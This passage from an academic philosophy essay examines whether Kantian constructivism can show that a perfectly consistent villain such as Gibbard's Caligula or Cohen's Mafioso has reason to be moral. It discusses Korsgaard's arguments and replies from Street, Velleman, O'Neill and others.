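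An opponent might reply that universal torture would kill so many people that total suffering would fall. But the maxim is to cause as much suffering as possible, so people who followed it would keep their victims alive if that caused more. Someone might also doubt that people who want to suffer really suffer when they get their wish. But a patient who agrees to an operation without anaesthetic wants it to go ahead and is still in agony.

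Caligula might find that others had already made everyone as miserable as possible, leaving him nothing to do. Korsgaard considers a similar objection to the maxim of helping the poor: if everyone followed it, there would be no poor people left to help. She answers that there is no contradiction, because this would fulfil the maxim's purpose in another, better way. Caligula can say the same about a world where everyone already suffers as much as possible.

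So Caligula's maxim seems to pass the first half of the test on the practical reading. Korsgaard describes killings from hatred as a hard case for this reading, and says that Kant has a similar difficulty wherever someone has "a diseased purpose" instead of pursuing an ordinary one selfishly. She does not blame Kant, because he designed his test for the temptation to make an exception of oneself, the kind of evil most people face. This is a fair defence of the test as a guide to everyday life, but it does not answer Gibbard's objection, because Kantian constructivism is a claim about all possible agents, however rare.

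Korsgaard (2024) explains in *How We Can Be Free* that it is permissible to act on a principle that could be a law for all rational beings. So if Caligula's maxim passed both halves of the test, his tortures would be permissible, which would be worse for Kantians than the conclusion that he is consistent.

A Kantian can still look for a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard's 1985 paper suggests that some purposes belong to any will, such as pursuing its ends effectively and being free to adopt new ones. Wilson, in *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant's Ethics*, similarly holds that universal laws must be consistent with the integrity and effective exercise of rational agency. Universal torture would leave little of either. But the impartial Caligula values his own agency only as a means. He would gladly lose it in a world where others were causing more suffering than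 he could. To find a contradiction in his will, the Kantian has to show that every agent must want to preserve his agency even when losing it would better serve his ends. Korsgaard's paper leaves open which purposes are essential to the will and how to prove that they are.

### Hare's fanatic

The English philosopher R. M. Hare came across a similar figure while developing a different test. He held that moral judgments are universal prescriptions, so a person who says he ought to do something also prescribes it for anyone in the same situation, including himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes his example of a creditor who wants to imprison his debtor but owes money to someone else. If the creditor says he ought to imprison his debtor, he must accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him. Even if he had no debts, he would have to prescribe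 his own imprisonment in case he ever did, which few people could do sincerely.

A fanatic can will his principle as a universal law. Philosophy Now's *RM Hare 1919 2002* gives the example of a sincere Nazi who wants all Jews killed and accepts that he too should be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare allowed that his argument does not work against such a person. It also fails against the impartial Caligula, who is willing to be tortured, but it works against the self-serving Caligula, because he will not prescribe his own torture.

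Onora O'Neill argues in *Consistency in action* that if a test depends on what people want, a change in their desires could make any type of act acceptable, as in the case of the fanatic. She thinks Kant's test avoids this problem because it does not refer to what anybody wants done. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998), she explains that the test concerns what people *can* will for all, not what they would will. On the practical reading, however, the result depends on the purpose in the maxim, and so on what the agent is trying to achieve. The impartial Caligula passes the test partly because his purpose is so unusual.

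Hare later tried to rule out nearly all fanatics. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that imagining being someone else means giving that person's preferences weight as if they were one's own. Anyone making a moral judgment must therefore weigh everyone's preferences equally, and an ideal counts only as one more preference. Suppose Caligula's desire to see three people tortured has a strength of 10, and each person's desire not to be tortured has a strength of 8. The total against him is 24, so he cannot say that he ought to torture them. His desire would outweigh theirs if its strength were 30, but Hare thought such fanatics were improbable, though possible.

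Caligula can resist this argument too. Someone can imagine craving heroin without now prescribing that he be given heroin if he ever craves it, and in the same way Caligula can imagine hating the pain while still prescribing that he suffer it. Hare also conceded that people can escape the constraints of morality by making no moral judgments, so Caligula could pursue suffering without ever judging that he ought to.

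### Principles that everyone can adopt

O'Neill's own reply to the villain concerns which principles people can adopt together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on constructivism, she thinks that limited, interdependent agents must be able to share reasoning without being coordinated in advance, so its principles must be ones that others could follow. She concludes that no group of agents can coherently adopt a principle that destroys or undermines the agency of any of its members. This rules out harming, coercing and deceiving people. A torturer, for example, disables his victim, who then cannot act on the torturer's principle or any other.

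Requiring that a principle can be willed as a universal law adds a condition on groups of agents to the requirement that each agent be consistent. Kleingeld discusses O'Neill's version of this reply, that the victims of killers cannot will their killers' maxims. Kleingeld suggests that Herman could answer that everyone can will the maxim if they do not yet know who will kill whom. The members of a retreating army can all adopt the policy that some of them will stay behind and die, before anyone knows who. A group of impartial Caligulas could adopt a policy of torture in the same way. O'Neill could insist that people must still be able to act on the principle while others apply it to them, but that would also prohibit the soldiers' policy. It would even count against the benevolent twin, who would torture one person to save two others from the same torture.

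Caligula can also ask why his reasoning has to be fit for a group. If O'Neill means that others must be able to understand it, he meets the condition, because anyone can see how he gets from wanting people to suffer to hurting them. If she means that everyone must be able to live by his principle together, the condition is much stronger, and he has no use for it when deciding alone what to do. To make her case against him, O'Neill has to prove that reasoning which fails the stronger condition is not reasoning at all.

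The American philosopher Stephen Engstrom has an account of willing that might show why Caligula could not will his principle as a universal law. In *The Form of Practical Knowledge* (2009), he treats willing as a kind of judgment about what is good to do, which aims at knowledge. When one person knows something, others can know it too, and they can agree without conflict. Engstrom thinks this also holds for practical knowledge, so everyone, including the people an agent acts on, must be able to share the agent's judgment about what to do. Suppose the self-serving Caligula judges that it is good for each person to pursue his own enjoyment at others' expense. Anyone who shared this judgment would have a conflict in his own will, because he would endorse both pursuing each person's ends and sacrificing them to everyone else's.

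Engstrom holds that Caligula cannot answer that he is reasoning only for himself, because knowledge is never for one person only. But Caligula has to grant this only if, in making practical judgments, he claims to know what everyone should judge good. Street would say that his judgments are true relative to his standpoint. His victims could share his knowledge that torture follows from his values and still have no reason to help him. Engstrom's argument therefore depends on rejecting Humean constructivism at the outset.

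The impartial Caligula could even accept Engstrom's account. He judges that it is good for there to be as much suffering as possible, which favours nobody and which everyone could in principle agree on. His victims disagree, but people also reject things that others know. To show that they could not share his judgment, Engstrom would need to argue that every agent necessarily wants his own ends to succeed in a way that conflicts with it. The impartial Caligula's only end is suffering, including his own, so he faces no such conflict.

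## Whether valuing anything commits Caligula to valuing other people

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard also argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, which for Kantians means the capacity to choose one's ends through reason. If she is right, then because Caligula values suffering, he is committed to valuing the people he tortures, whether or not he could will that everyone act as he does.

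The argument has four steps.

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they can act only on what they take to be a reason.
2. What a person takes to be a reason depends on her *practical identities*. These are descriptions under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being someone's friend or belonging to a religion.
3. People need such identities because they are human. Anyone who acts on a reason therefore treats this need as important, and in doing so values her own humanity.
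4. Other people are human in the same way, so she must value their humanity too.

Korsgaard does not claim that the reasons we get from our humanity always outweigh the ones we get from our other identities. But even a weak reason against torture would defeat the Caligula objection.

### Choosing an identity

Caligula can accept step 1, since he already treats other people's suffering as a reason.

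Caligula can also accept step 2 without much difficulty. He might think of himself as the enemy of human happiness and find his life worth living under that description. Korsgaard allows that a person can see herself as the steward of her own interests or the slave of her passions, and says that moral obligation is "not yet on the table" at this stage. O'Shea objects in *A Law of One's Own* that showing we must treat some of our identities as sources of reasons does not show which ones. G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso, whose identity seems to oblige him to commit crimes, illustrates the same problem.

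The impartial Caligula might add that his reasons have nothing to do with how he sees himself. A doctor who finds someone bleeding in the street stops because the person is bleeding, perhaps without thinking about being a doctor. In the same way, Caligula tortures people because it hurts them. Korsgaard can reply that anyone who acts for a reason is committed to a principle, and that Caligula's principle is his identity whether or not he thinks about it. But if having an identity only means having a principle, a person can have an identity without valuing himself, and step 3 requires that he value himself.

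### Where justification may stop

Korsgaard models step 3 on an argument she finds in Kant. We regard our ends as good, but most of them are not good in themselves, so something else must make them good. Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, illustrates this with a decision to eat chocolate. Eating it is good only if the person wants it. Satisfying a want is good only if it contributes to her happiness, which is why a gout sufferer who craves red meat should not have any. Her happiness is good only if she deserves it, and she deserves it only if she is morally good. On Korsgaard's view, this regress ends with a good will, which she regards as the capacity for rational choice when someone exercises it successfully.

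The self-serving Caligula can accept part of the Kantian argument. He thinks torture is good because he wants to do it, and that satisfying this want is good because it makes him happy. But he would deny that his happiness is good only if he deserves it. That is a moral claim, so a Kantian trying to show that Caligula is committed to morality cannot assume it. The impartial Caligula accepts even less of the argument, because he thinks that suffering is good and that nothing else makes it good.

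O'Shea quotes Korsgaard's demand that reflection continue until it is "impossible, unnecessary, or incoherent" to ask why again. Formal coherence does not require Caligula to go that far. On Gibbard's account of planning, both he and his benevolent twin can start from their attitudes to suffering without grounding them in anything further. Most people would be surprised to hear that they cannot justifiably object to suffering until they have traced the objection back to their own capacity for choice.

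A Kantian might accept this surprising result and say that Caligula and his twin both owe us a further justification. But even if justification must end somewhere, it does not follow that it ends with humanity rather than suffering. To show that it ends with humanity, Korsgaard needs another premise in Kahn's reconstruction, that nothing is objectively good independently of rational beings. Someone who rejects this premise has a different theory of value, and he can be wrong about it without being inconsistent. But all constructivists accept something like the premise, which raises the question of what would follow if Caligula accepted it too.

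### Must the source of value be valuable?

Suppose Caligula agrees that suffering is good only because he values it. Korsgaard used to argue that he must then value himself, because the condition of all value must itself have value. Many critics reject this inference. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that people can value a dress for its own sake because it belonged to Princess Diana. Admirers of the dress usually admire Diana too, but a collector can value a letter for its own sake because a notorious murderer wrote it, while thinking that the murderer was worthless. The letter owes its value to the murderer, but this gives the collector no reason to value him.

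Michael Ridge and Michael Bukoski have also argued that Korsgaard's derivation fails, though Bukoski thinks she can answer many of the usual objections. Kerstein (2001) notes in *Korsgaard's Kantian Arguments for the Value of Humanity* that few claims seem more obvious than that humanity is valuable. But Kantians also want to show that reason compels us to recognise this value, so they have to show that Caligula contradicts himself when he rejects it.

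In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) no longer relies on the general thesis about conditions of value. She starts instead from the idea that valuing a person normally means treating what that person chooses or cares about as worth pursuing. A mother shows that she values her son partly by caring about what matters to him. Likewise, Korsgaard says, if you treat the objects of your interests as valuable "for no further reason than that they are your interests", you show that you value yourself. This avoids the problem of the letter, because the collector does not care about anything merely because the murderer cared about it.

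The new argument works quite well against the self-serving Caligula. He thinks his enjoyment is worth pursuing because it is his, so he values himself and would probably happily admit it.

Korsgaard's test does not show that the impartial Caligula values himself, since he does not pursue suffering merely because it interests him. Suppose someone offers him a pill that would end his interest in suffering, and promises that if he takes it, two new torturers will do twice as much harm as he could have. He would take the pill. If he thought suffering was good only because it interested him, he would have no reason to arrange for more of it after his interest had gone. A mother might similarly agree to forget her son if that were the only way to save his life, because she thinks his life would matter even if she stopped caring about it.

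Korsgaard could reply that Caligula is the source of the value whatever he thinks, since suffering is good because he cares about it. But this raises the problem of the letter again. Caligula could accept that he is the source and still regard himself as worthless, unless the source of a value must itself be valuable, a thesis Korsgaard no longer defends.

There may still be a psychological link between valuing other things and valuing oneself. Langton (2007) discusses Maria, who wrote to Kant in despair. Nothing attracted her, and she found herself "superfluous, unnecessary". Her two kinds of indifference went together, as Korsgaard would expect. The impartial Caligula, by contrast, is full of purpose but regards himself as a tool that he would give up for a better one. Perhaps no human being could live like this for long, but to refute Possibility, Korsgaard would have to show that no agent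 could.

### Street's objection

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard presents step 3 as a question. Once a person sees that she needs a practical identity because she is human, she can ask whether it really matters what human beings do. Korsgaard thinks the person has "no option but to say yes", because otherwise she would have no reasons and could not act.

Street objects that people cannot step back from all their values at once and still ask whether those values are justified. A person can question one value by relying on others, for instance by asking whether her ambition is good for her family. But if she sets all her values aside, she has no standard left for answering, so on Street's view neither yes nor no is right. Her question is like asking whether a move is legal without specifying a game.

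The question has an answer if she keeps some of her values, but the answer depends on which ones. Caligula would say that what human beings do matters a great deal because it determines how much they suffer, and he can say this without valuing anyone's humanity.

Street also finds an ambiguity in the claim that an agent must value something. It might mean that every agent has a reason to value something that does not depend on the values she already has. But a constructivist cannot start from such a reason, since she holds that there are none. On the other reading, the claim only describes what we call an agent, much as "a parent must have children" describes what we call a parent without giving anyone a reason to have children. Someone who took nothing to be a reason would then not be an agent, but she would not be ignoring a reason to value something.

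The best Kantian reply starts from an end Caligula is already pursuing, so it does not require him to step back from all his values. Street accepts that people have reason to take the means to their ends. Some means, such as being alive and having some freedom to act, are necessary for any end, so every agent has a reason to secure them. This reason comes from the agent's own standpoint, not just from the meaning of the word "agent". The American philosopher Alan Gewirth built a moral theory on this idea in *Reason and Morality* (1978).

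I think this reply shows that Street's two readings are not the only ones, but it gives Caligula only limited reasons. Even someone who plans to kill himself has a reason to stay alive, since he must be alive to do it, but that reason lasts only until then. The reply gives the impartial Caligula, who values his agency only as a means, no reason to value his humanity as an end. It also covers only the means to his own ends, which include his own freedom but not his prisoner's.

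### From his own humanity to his victim's

Even if the argument has worked so far and Caligula values his own humanity, he can still ask why he should value anyone else's. Korsgaard admits in her lectures that consistency alone does not force him to. A bidder can grant that her rival has reasons too without sharing them. In the same way, Caligula need not share his victim's reasons, and the two may be "eternally at odds". Korsgaard adds that even if consistency did require him to treat his victim well, that would show only that he owed this treatment to himself, not to the victim.

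Korsgaard's 2021 paper tries to show that valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing other people's. It distinguishes two ways of valuing humanity. If humanity is a valuable property, like intelligence, a person might care about having it herself and not care whether others do. Korsgaard thinks Kant meant instead that humanity gives people a standing, as citizenship does. A citizen who says she may vote because she is a citizen cannot deny that other citizens may vote too. According to Korsgaard, we claim a similar standing whenever we choose an end, because we treat our choice as a law that other people should respect. She concludes that we must grant them the same standing, and that using force on someone denies it, as taking away a citizen's vote would.

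The voting analogy works only if everyone is voting in the same election. Caligula can instead compare his choices to signatures on cheques. His signature authorises payments from his own account, and he admits that his victim's signature does the same for the victim's account. He claims no power that he denies to the victim, yet he has no reason to pay the victim's bills. Korsgaard would answer that he expects others not to interfere with him. But the self-serving Caligula expects this because he has guards, and he need not believe that his victims would be wrong to fight back.

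Defenders of Korsgaard can argue more directly that if Caligula's humanity has value just because he is an agent, then being an agent is sufficient for having that value, and his victim has it too. De Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, calls this the argument from the sufficiency of agency. De Maagt finds it more promising than Korsgaard's better-known argument that reasons are public, but concludes that her version still fails to justify a moral principle that binds everyone. Other versions might do better. Caligula can answer the simple version by saying that being an agent is sufficient for having value *to oneself*. He can accept that this is also true of his victim without valuing his victim.

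Caligula might also say that he values his humanity only as his own. Kahn discusses a similar claim from a debate about animals, in which critics suggest that we value our animal nature only because it belongs to a rational being. Korsgaard replies that nobody could sincerely believe this. She asks us to imagine that we are about to lose our reason and can decide now whether we will be tortured afterwards. Surely, she argues, we would still think the torture mattered. Kahn doubts that everyone would. When Kahn asks students whether they should fear torture that will happen after their memories are erased, only a handful say yes.

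Korsgaard's test cannot refute Caligula's position, whatever the students' answers show about animals. In the test, someone imagines losing a property he says he cares about and considers whether he would still mind being tortured. Caligula can imagine losing his throne or even his reason, but as long as he is the one who will be tortured, what he minds is still his own suffering. Korsgaard also objects that nothing in her argument supports restricting the value to his own humanity. But she claims that consistency requires him to extend it to other people, and that claim fails if he can consistently value only his own humanity. Kahn points out that people care about what happens to particular corpses without valuing corpses in general.

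In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard relies on the claim that reasons are public. She follows Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be intelligible to only one person, and holds that people can share reasons as they share meanings. If a victim asks his tormentor "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", she argues, the tormentor cannot hear this as mere noise. He realises that he would resent such treatment and think that the other person had an obligation to stop, so he must admit that he has the same obligation. Caligula can reply that he can understand a reason without accepting it. The self-serving Caligula would hate to be tortured, but he need not think that his torturer would have a reason to stop. The impartial Caligula would not even resent being tortured, and he understands the victim's plea but takes it as a sign that the torture is working.

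Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, explores a different view, on which being an agent involves standing in relations of mutual recognition with other agents. If this is right, nobody could become a Caligula entirely alone. But Caligula may recognise other people as agents without wishing them well. Humiliating someone, for example, depends on knowing that they have a will of their own. The recognition that makes someone an agent would help the Kantian only if it included giving weight to what other people want.

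The step from Caligula valuing his own humanity to valuing his victim's would be much easier if choosing something gave it a value that everyone had to respect. His victim's choice not to be hurt would then give Caligula some reason to stop, even if his own choice also gave him a reason to continue. Stern and Watts (2019), in *Valuing humanity*, argue that Korsgaard's argument needs humanity to have absolute value, which they think is too much to attribute to it.

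The two Caligulas deny different parts of the claim that choice creates value for everyone. The self-serving one agrees that his choices give him reasons, but denies that they give reasons to anyone else. The impartial one thinks that everyone has reason to increase suffering, but denies that this is because he chose it. Both can still value what they value. So Korsgaard cannot derive the claim, on which her argument mostly depends, merely from the fact that Caligula values something.

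## Cohen's Mafioso and obligations that come from an immoral identity

Korsgaard's account of obligation faces another problem, which would remain even if she could show that everyone who values anything must value humanity. In her lectures, she derives people's obligations from what their practical identities forbid. Practical identities are the descriptions under which people value themselves. We can remind a psychiatrist of her duty just by saying that psychiatrists do not betray their patients' confidences. If a person would rather die than betray an identity, Korsgaard says, the obligation is unconditional, because violating it would destroy her sense of who she is.

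G. A. Cohen, a Canadian political philosopher who taught at Oxford, commented on Korsgaard's lectures in *Reason, Humanity, and the Moral Law* (1996). He described an idealised Mafioso who has everything that creates obligations on her account. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, which matters as much to him as moral principles matter to most people. He does not believe in relieving suffering because it is suffering, or in keeping promises because they are promises. When the code requires him to kill an informer who used to be his friend, he pities the man and is tempted to let him go, but he steels himself because he could not live with himself if he went soft. On Korsgaard's account, he seems to have an obligation to commit murder.

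The Mafioso, unlike Caligula, governs himself by a law. He keeps his word to his associates when honour demands it, and would risk his life for the code. Caligula recognises no duties, and his cruelty never requires him to resist a temptation. Gibbard used Caligula to argue that consistency gives an agent too few obligations, whereas Cohen objects that Korsgaard's theory produces too many. A Kantian cannot answer Cohen just by showing that the Mafioso has a reason to spare the informer, because the Mafioso could have that reason and still be obliged to kill. So Cohen, unlike Gibbard, does not need a perfectly coherent villain.

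Cohen also thinks people can do wrong without threatening their identity. In a passage quoted by the blogger Matthew Wang Downing, he says he could give nothing to help people dying far away, have a bad conscience about it, and still be himself. He might even think that such selfishness was typical of him.

### A law that its maker can repeal

Cohen's companion argument comes from Thomas Hobbes, who held that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws because he can repeal any law that troubles him. If people make the laws they live by, as Korsgaard thinks, each of them is in the sovereign's position. Cohen accepts that a law binds its maker until he repeals it, but he sees "not much 'must' in a 'must' that you can readily get rid of". He thinks Kant avoids this problem because, for Kant, reason settles what the moral law requires and nobody can repeal it. But Korsgaard makes the law depend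 on how people think of themselves, which can change.

Korsgaard replies that a person cannot repeal such a law at will. When someone makes up his mind, he settles on a principle that covers later occasions of the same kind. If he dropped the principle whenever he felt like it, he would never have decided anything, and would only be a place where "impulses are at play". So he can change his law only by changing his mind, and he needs a reason to do that.

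Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, objects that such reasons are too easy to come by if people create them by adopting principles. To adapt one of his examples, a man who has resolved to eat less could adopt the principle that overeating is fine on Tuesdays, and then overeat on the grounds that it is Tuesday. But Velleman finds a better answer elsewhere in Korsgaard's theory. On her view, a reason usually consists of a desire or impulse together with a principle that endorses it. People cannot choose their desires on the spot, and they take on and shed identities slowly. The Mafioso therefore cannot get rid of his code just by deciding to.

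This is a fairly good answer to Hobbes, but it makes the Mafioso a harder case for Korsgaard, because the more difficult it is to escape a self-made law, the more firmly his code binds him. She needs to explain why the moral law has an authority over him that the code lacks, even though both come from his own will.

### Obligations that are real but not final

Korsgaard's *Reply* (1996) to her commentators holds that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, because he has endorsed his code and "it is the endorsement that does the normative work". She rejects the answer that he only feels as if he had an obligation to kill, though she admits that it would be "intellectually tidy".

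However, Korsgaard thinks the Mafioso also has a deeper obligation to give up his role. If he asked why strength and honour matter, she argues, he would find that they matter only because his humanity does, and this would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity. She adds that reflection has its own rule, which is to continue until there is nothing further to ask. Since the Mafioso has begun to reflect, he ought to follow this rule, and doing so would lead him out of the Mafia.

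This reply moves between what the Mafioso endorses now and what he would endorse after full reflection. If his present endorsements create his obligations, the code binds him, but it is unclear why a value he has never endorsed should bind him too. If only endorsements that survive full reflection create obligations, morality may bind him, but the code does not. Korsgaard can answer that he already endorses the value of humanity, without noticing, whenever he acts for a reason. Then he has two real obligations that conflict, and she has to say which one takes priority.

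Calling one obligation deeper does not show that it is stronger. In her lectures, Korsgaard accepts that obligations can conflict but does not address how to choose between them. She does treat a person's willingness to die rather than violate an obligation as a sign that it is unconditional. By that measure, the Mafioso's code is the stronger obligation, since he would die for his honour and has never thought about humanity.

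The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a stricter Kantian view, on which a role binds someone only if he endorses it on reflection, and this requires testing it against a universal principle. The Mafioso cannot justify his conduct on universal principles, so he fails as a rational agent and has no obligation to murder. Accepting this view means giving up what Korsgaard conceded to Cohen.

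Whether the Mafioso's maxim passes the test also depends on whom the principle must cover. At the stage of the lectures where Korsgaard explains obligation in general, the test is whether a maxim could be a law for a being "with the identity in question". She admits that this leaves an "element of relativism" until she adds the argument about humanity. The Mafioso can will that every man of honour should punish informers, and that his associates should punish him if he ever informed. He fails the test only if he applies it as one human being among others, and he needs a reason to give that identity priority over the Mafia identity he would die for.

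### Is full reflection more than consistency?

The rule that we must keep asking until no question remains goes beyond formal coherence, so Korsgaard has to explain why it binds the Mafioso. O'Shea describes a dilemma for any theory on which we make all norms ourselves. If no prior standard governs which laws a person gives himself, his choice is arbitrary. If one does, he did not make that standard, and his own lawmaking looks redundant. The same dilemma applies to the rule that we must keep asking. If it binds the Mafioso only because he endorses it, he could endorse a more convenient rule instead, such as asking questions only until they threaten his honour. If it binds him whether or not he endorses it, at least one norm does not depend on his endorsement.

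Korsgaard would say that the rule belongs to reflection itself, so nobody who reflects can pick a different one. But people often reflect to settle one doubt and stop when they have settled it. The Mafioso wonders whether sparing his friend would be dishonourable, decides that it would, and has then finished the reflection he set out to do.

Even if the Mafioso has to keep reflecting, the rule does not determine what he will conclude. Korsgaard says that he would arrive at the value of humanity "if my other arguments go through". Her reply to Cohen therefore relies on her argument that valuing anything commits us to valuing humanity, and gives that argument no further support.

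If a Mafioso reflects as far as he can and stays in the Mafia, his reasons and obligations depend partly on why he stays. He may lack the time or courage to reflect further, in which case Korsgaard can say that he has missed something his own values imply, as a student might miss the last step of a proof. He would then have a reason to leave that he cannot see, but his code would still have the authority that Korsgaard grants it.

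But another Mafioso might ask every question, make no mistake, and conclude that honour matters in itself. If he is possible, he is a coherent villain, and Dependence implies that he has no reason to leave unless one follows from his code or his other values. No deeper obligation would then conflict with his obligation to kill. Korsgaard has to deny that he is possible, and to do that she has to identify the question he failed to ask or the mistake he made. If she says only that he has not reflected fully, she is defining full reflection as reflection that ends in agreement with Kant.

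The philosopher Carla Bagnoli openly requires more than consistency from practical reflection. In *The Mafioso Case* (2009), she argues that proper reflection requires relating to others as having equal standing. Immoralists cannot do this, so in her view they lack full autonomy. She does not think that reason requires them to be moral on pain of incoherence. She thinks its authority shows when it makes available a change that makes sense for them to undertake.

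This fits the Mafioso rather well. He already knows what it is to respect his associates and want their respect, and he might come to see outsiders in the same way. If the change made no sense to him, however, then on Bagnoli's account he would lack a kind of autonomy but would not be inconsistent, and he might not care about lacking that autonomy.

Tying autonomy to full reflection can also make too many actions count as unfree. *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity* notes the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg's objection that Korsgaard treats people as not free when they act for reasons that come from non-moral identities. This would make it harder to hold the Mafioso responsible for his murders. It would also mean that a violinist who practises because she is a musician is unfree, which nobody would normally say.

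### Reasons to kill and reasons to stop being a killer

Velleman accepts Korsgaard's concession in "Willing the Law". Orthodox Kantians hold that a wrongdoer is irrational and that his act is irrational too, because the balance of reasons is always against it. Velleman keeps the first claim but gives up the second. He calls the result "concessive Kantianism" and suggests that Korsgaard's own theory leads to it.

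To show how an irrational person can act rationally, Velleman describes someone who wants both great wealth and a simple life of reflection. She may weigh her reasons expertly and always act on the strongest, but there is something irrational about keeping goals that she cannot achieve together. The Mafioso, on Velleman's reading, is in a similar position. His reasons may on balance favour killing the informer, but his humanity gives him reasons to stop being a mobster. Shooting is rational given the reasons he has, even though it is irrational for him to be someone who has those reasons.

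Velleman explains why the Mafioso's humanity does not count against the killing itself by comparing Korsgaard with Kant. On Kant's theory, anyone who decides to kill must at the same time will a general principle of killing, and the contradiction in willing that principle stands in his way. But Korsgaard's Mafioso adopted his principle long ago, so he does not have to adopt it again when he pulls the trigger. His humanity counts against having the identity of a mobster, which he cannot give up in a moment.

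Velleman allows that the Mafioso might drop his gun and walk away for good by pretending for a moment that he was only a human being, deciding from scratch what to be. This would go against the balance of his reasons, so Velleman describes it as an irrational leap to a greater rationality. Velleman also assumes that the killing would still be morally wrong. So on the concessive view, a fully rational person would act morally, but an actual murderer may have sufficient reason to commit murder.

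Velleman perhaps separates the two kinds of reason too sharply. A smoker who has a reason to quit has some reason to refuse the next cigarette, because refusing it is part of quitting. Likewise, sparing the informer could be part of leaving the Mafia, so a reason to leave would also be some reason not to shoot. The Mafioso's other reasons might easily outweigh it, but Universality requires only that there be a reason. A Kantian could therefore accept much of Velleman's picture without giving up Universality.

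The philosopher Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin defends the orthodox view that moral obligations are inescapable and override all other obligations. In *Deep Reflection* (2016), he argues that Cohen and Velleman both overlook how inadequate reflection explains immoral action. He thinks that Cohen exaggerates the difference between Korsgaard and Kant over the source of moral norms, and that Korsgaard's account of practical reason in an early paper can deal with the Mafioso. Citing a 1986 paper by Korsgaard, Velleman reports a Kantian argument of this kind, that a person may have a reason even if it fails to move him, and be irrational in not responding to it. The Mafioso would then have had a decisive reason to spare the informer all along.

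Mitchell-Yellin argues against Velleman that the concessive reading confuses Velleman's own view of agency with Korsgaard's. Korsgaard's claim that people can step back from their impulses partly supports this. The Mafioso can step back with the gun in his hand, however long ago he adopted his code. If shooting means endorsing the code again, his humanity can count directly against shooting.

This defence makes it harder to answer Hobbes. If the Mafioso must endorse his code again each time he acts on it, his earlier decisions no longer seem to bind him. Korsgaard could accept this about the code and say that the value of humanity is different, because nobody can repeal it and still act for reasons. That would explain why morality has an authority that the code lacks. But this reply requires every agent to value humanity, and the argument for that claim failed against Caligula.

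Velleman's weaker theory, concessive Kantianism, needs the same claim. He says that critics of Kant will have to look further for counterexamples, because his theory already allows for hardened wrongdoers who lack sufficient reason to act morally. On this view, the Mafioso is irrational because his role conflicts with his commitment to humanity. Caligula has only one aim, and if he has no commitment to humanity, nothing conflicts with that aim. He would then be a counterexample even to concessive Kantianism.

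## Requirements of unity and agency that go beyond consistency

Caligula's cruelty is consistent with all his other attitudes, so a Kantian who wants to show that he is at fault has to find a fault other than inconsistency. Several philosophers think there is one, because being an agent, or a good one, takes more than consistent attitudes. Korsgaard argues that agents have to be unified in a way that tyrants are not. Michael Smith argues that an ideal agent wants to protect everyone's ability to reason. Alan Gewirth argues that every agent has to claim rights, which he must then grant to other people.

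### Plato's tyrant

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard asks what makes a movement something a person does rather than something that happens in her. She answers with Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book, illustrates the comparison with a Canadian commentator who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology. He speaks only for himself, whereas the foreign minister can make the same demand on behalf of Canada, because Canada's constitution gives her that role. Likewise, a person acts when her reason approves what a desire proposes. If the desire moves her without going through reason, a part of her has caused something, but she has not acted. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008), Korsgaard concludes that an action is good when the person chooses it in a way that unifies her.

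Plato's *Republic* describes several souls with bad constitutions. One is ruled by honour, another by prudence, and a third by whatever it wants at the moment. The worst is the tyrant's, which is ruled by a single obsession. Korsgaard thinks that these principles unify a person less well than justice does, and that the tyrant is the least unified of all. The charge against Caligula would be that his cruelty determines his ends and he uses reason only to find the means.

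Plato's own tyrant is driven by his lusts, rarely does what he really wants, and is full of regret. Caligula regrets nothing and can resist an urge. When he is about to kill a prisoner in anger, he may stop because a slower death would hurt more. In doing so, he steps back from an impulse and judges it by a principle, as Korsgaard says agents do.

Korsgaard's main example of disunity is very unlike Caligula. Jeremy, a student, sits down to revise but goes for a walk to clear his head. A book in a shop window distracts him, and then a friend takes him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache. He goes home without having had his beer, read the book or done any work, because each new impulse keeps him from carrying out the last. Caligula doesn't have this problem, but Korsgaard ranks the single-minded tyrant below Jeremy.

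*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* argues that Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. In a thin sense, anyone who governs himself by a principle is unified, whatever the principle is. In a richer sense, some principles unify people better than others. Even if all agents need the thin kind of unity, it does not follow that they need the richer kind. Many republics divide power between institutions on purpose, and this does not make their constitutions defective. Korsgaard says that only the just person can follow her principles whatever happens, and that people with other principles sometimes lose their unity. But a man who lives for honour can also follow his principle whatever happens, since he can always do the most honourable thing open to him, and the same is true of Caligula and cruelty.

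If having one consuming aim made Caligula disunified, his benevolent twin, who cares only about reducing suffering, would be disunified too. Korsgaard might accept this. In a passage quoted in *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (Chappell 2010), she calls the utilitarian's principle "a tyranny". But then her objection is to single-mindedness, not cruelty, and a torturer with several other interests and a settled way of dividing his time among them would escape it.

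### From a unified self to other people

Korsgaard also connects unity with how we treat others. One of her arguments uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. He expects to grow more conservative, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with his later self because he treats reasons as private, with force only for the person who has them. To be unified over time, she argues, people must treat reasons as public. Caligula would then have to treat his victims' reasons as reasons for him too.

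Caligula does not expect his values to change, so he has no conflict with a later self. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* points out that private reasons can also unify a life. Suppose the nobleman thinks that each nobleman has a reason to give his estates to his own serfs. This reason applies to him at every age, and he can condemn his later self for ignoring it, but it gives nobody else a reason to help his serfs.

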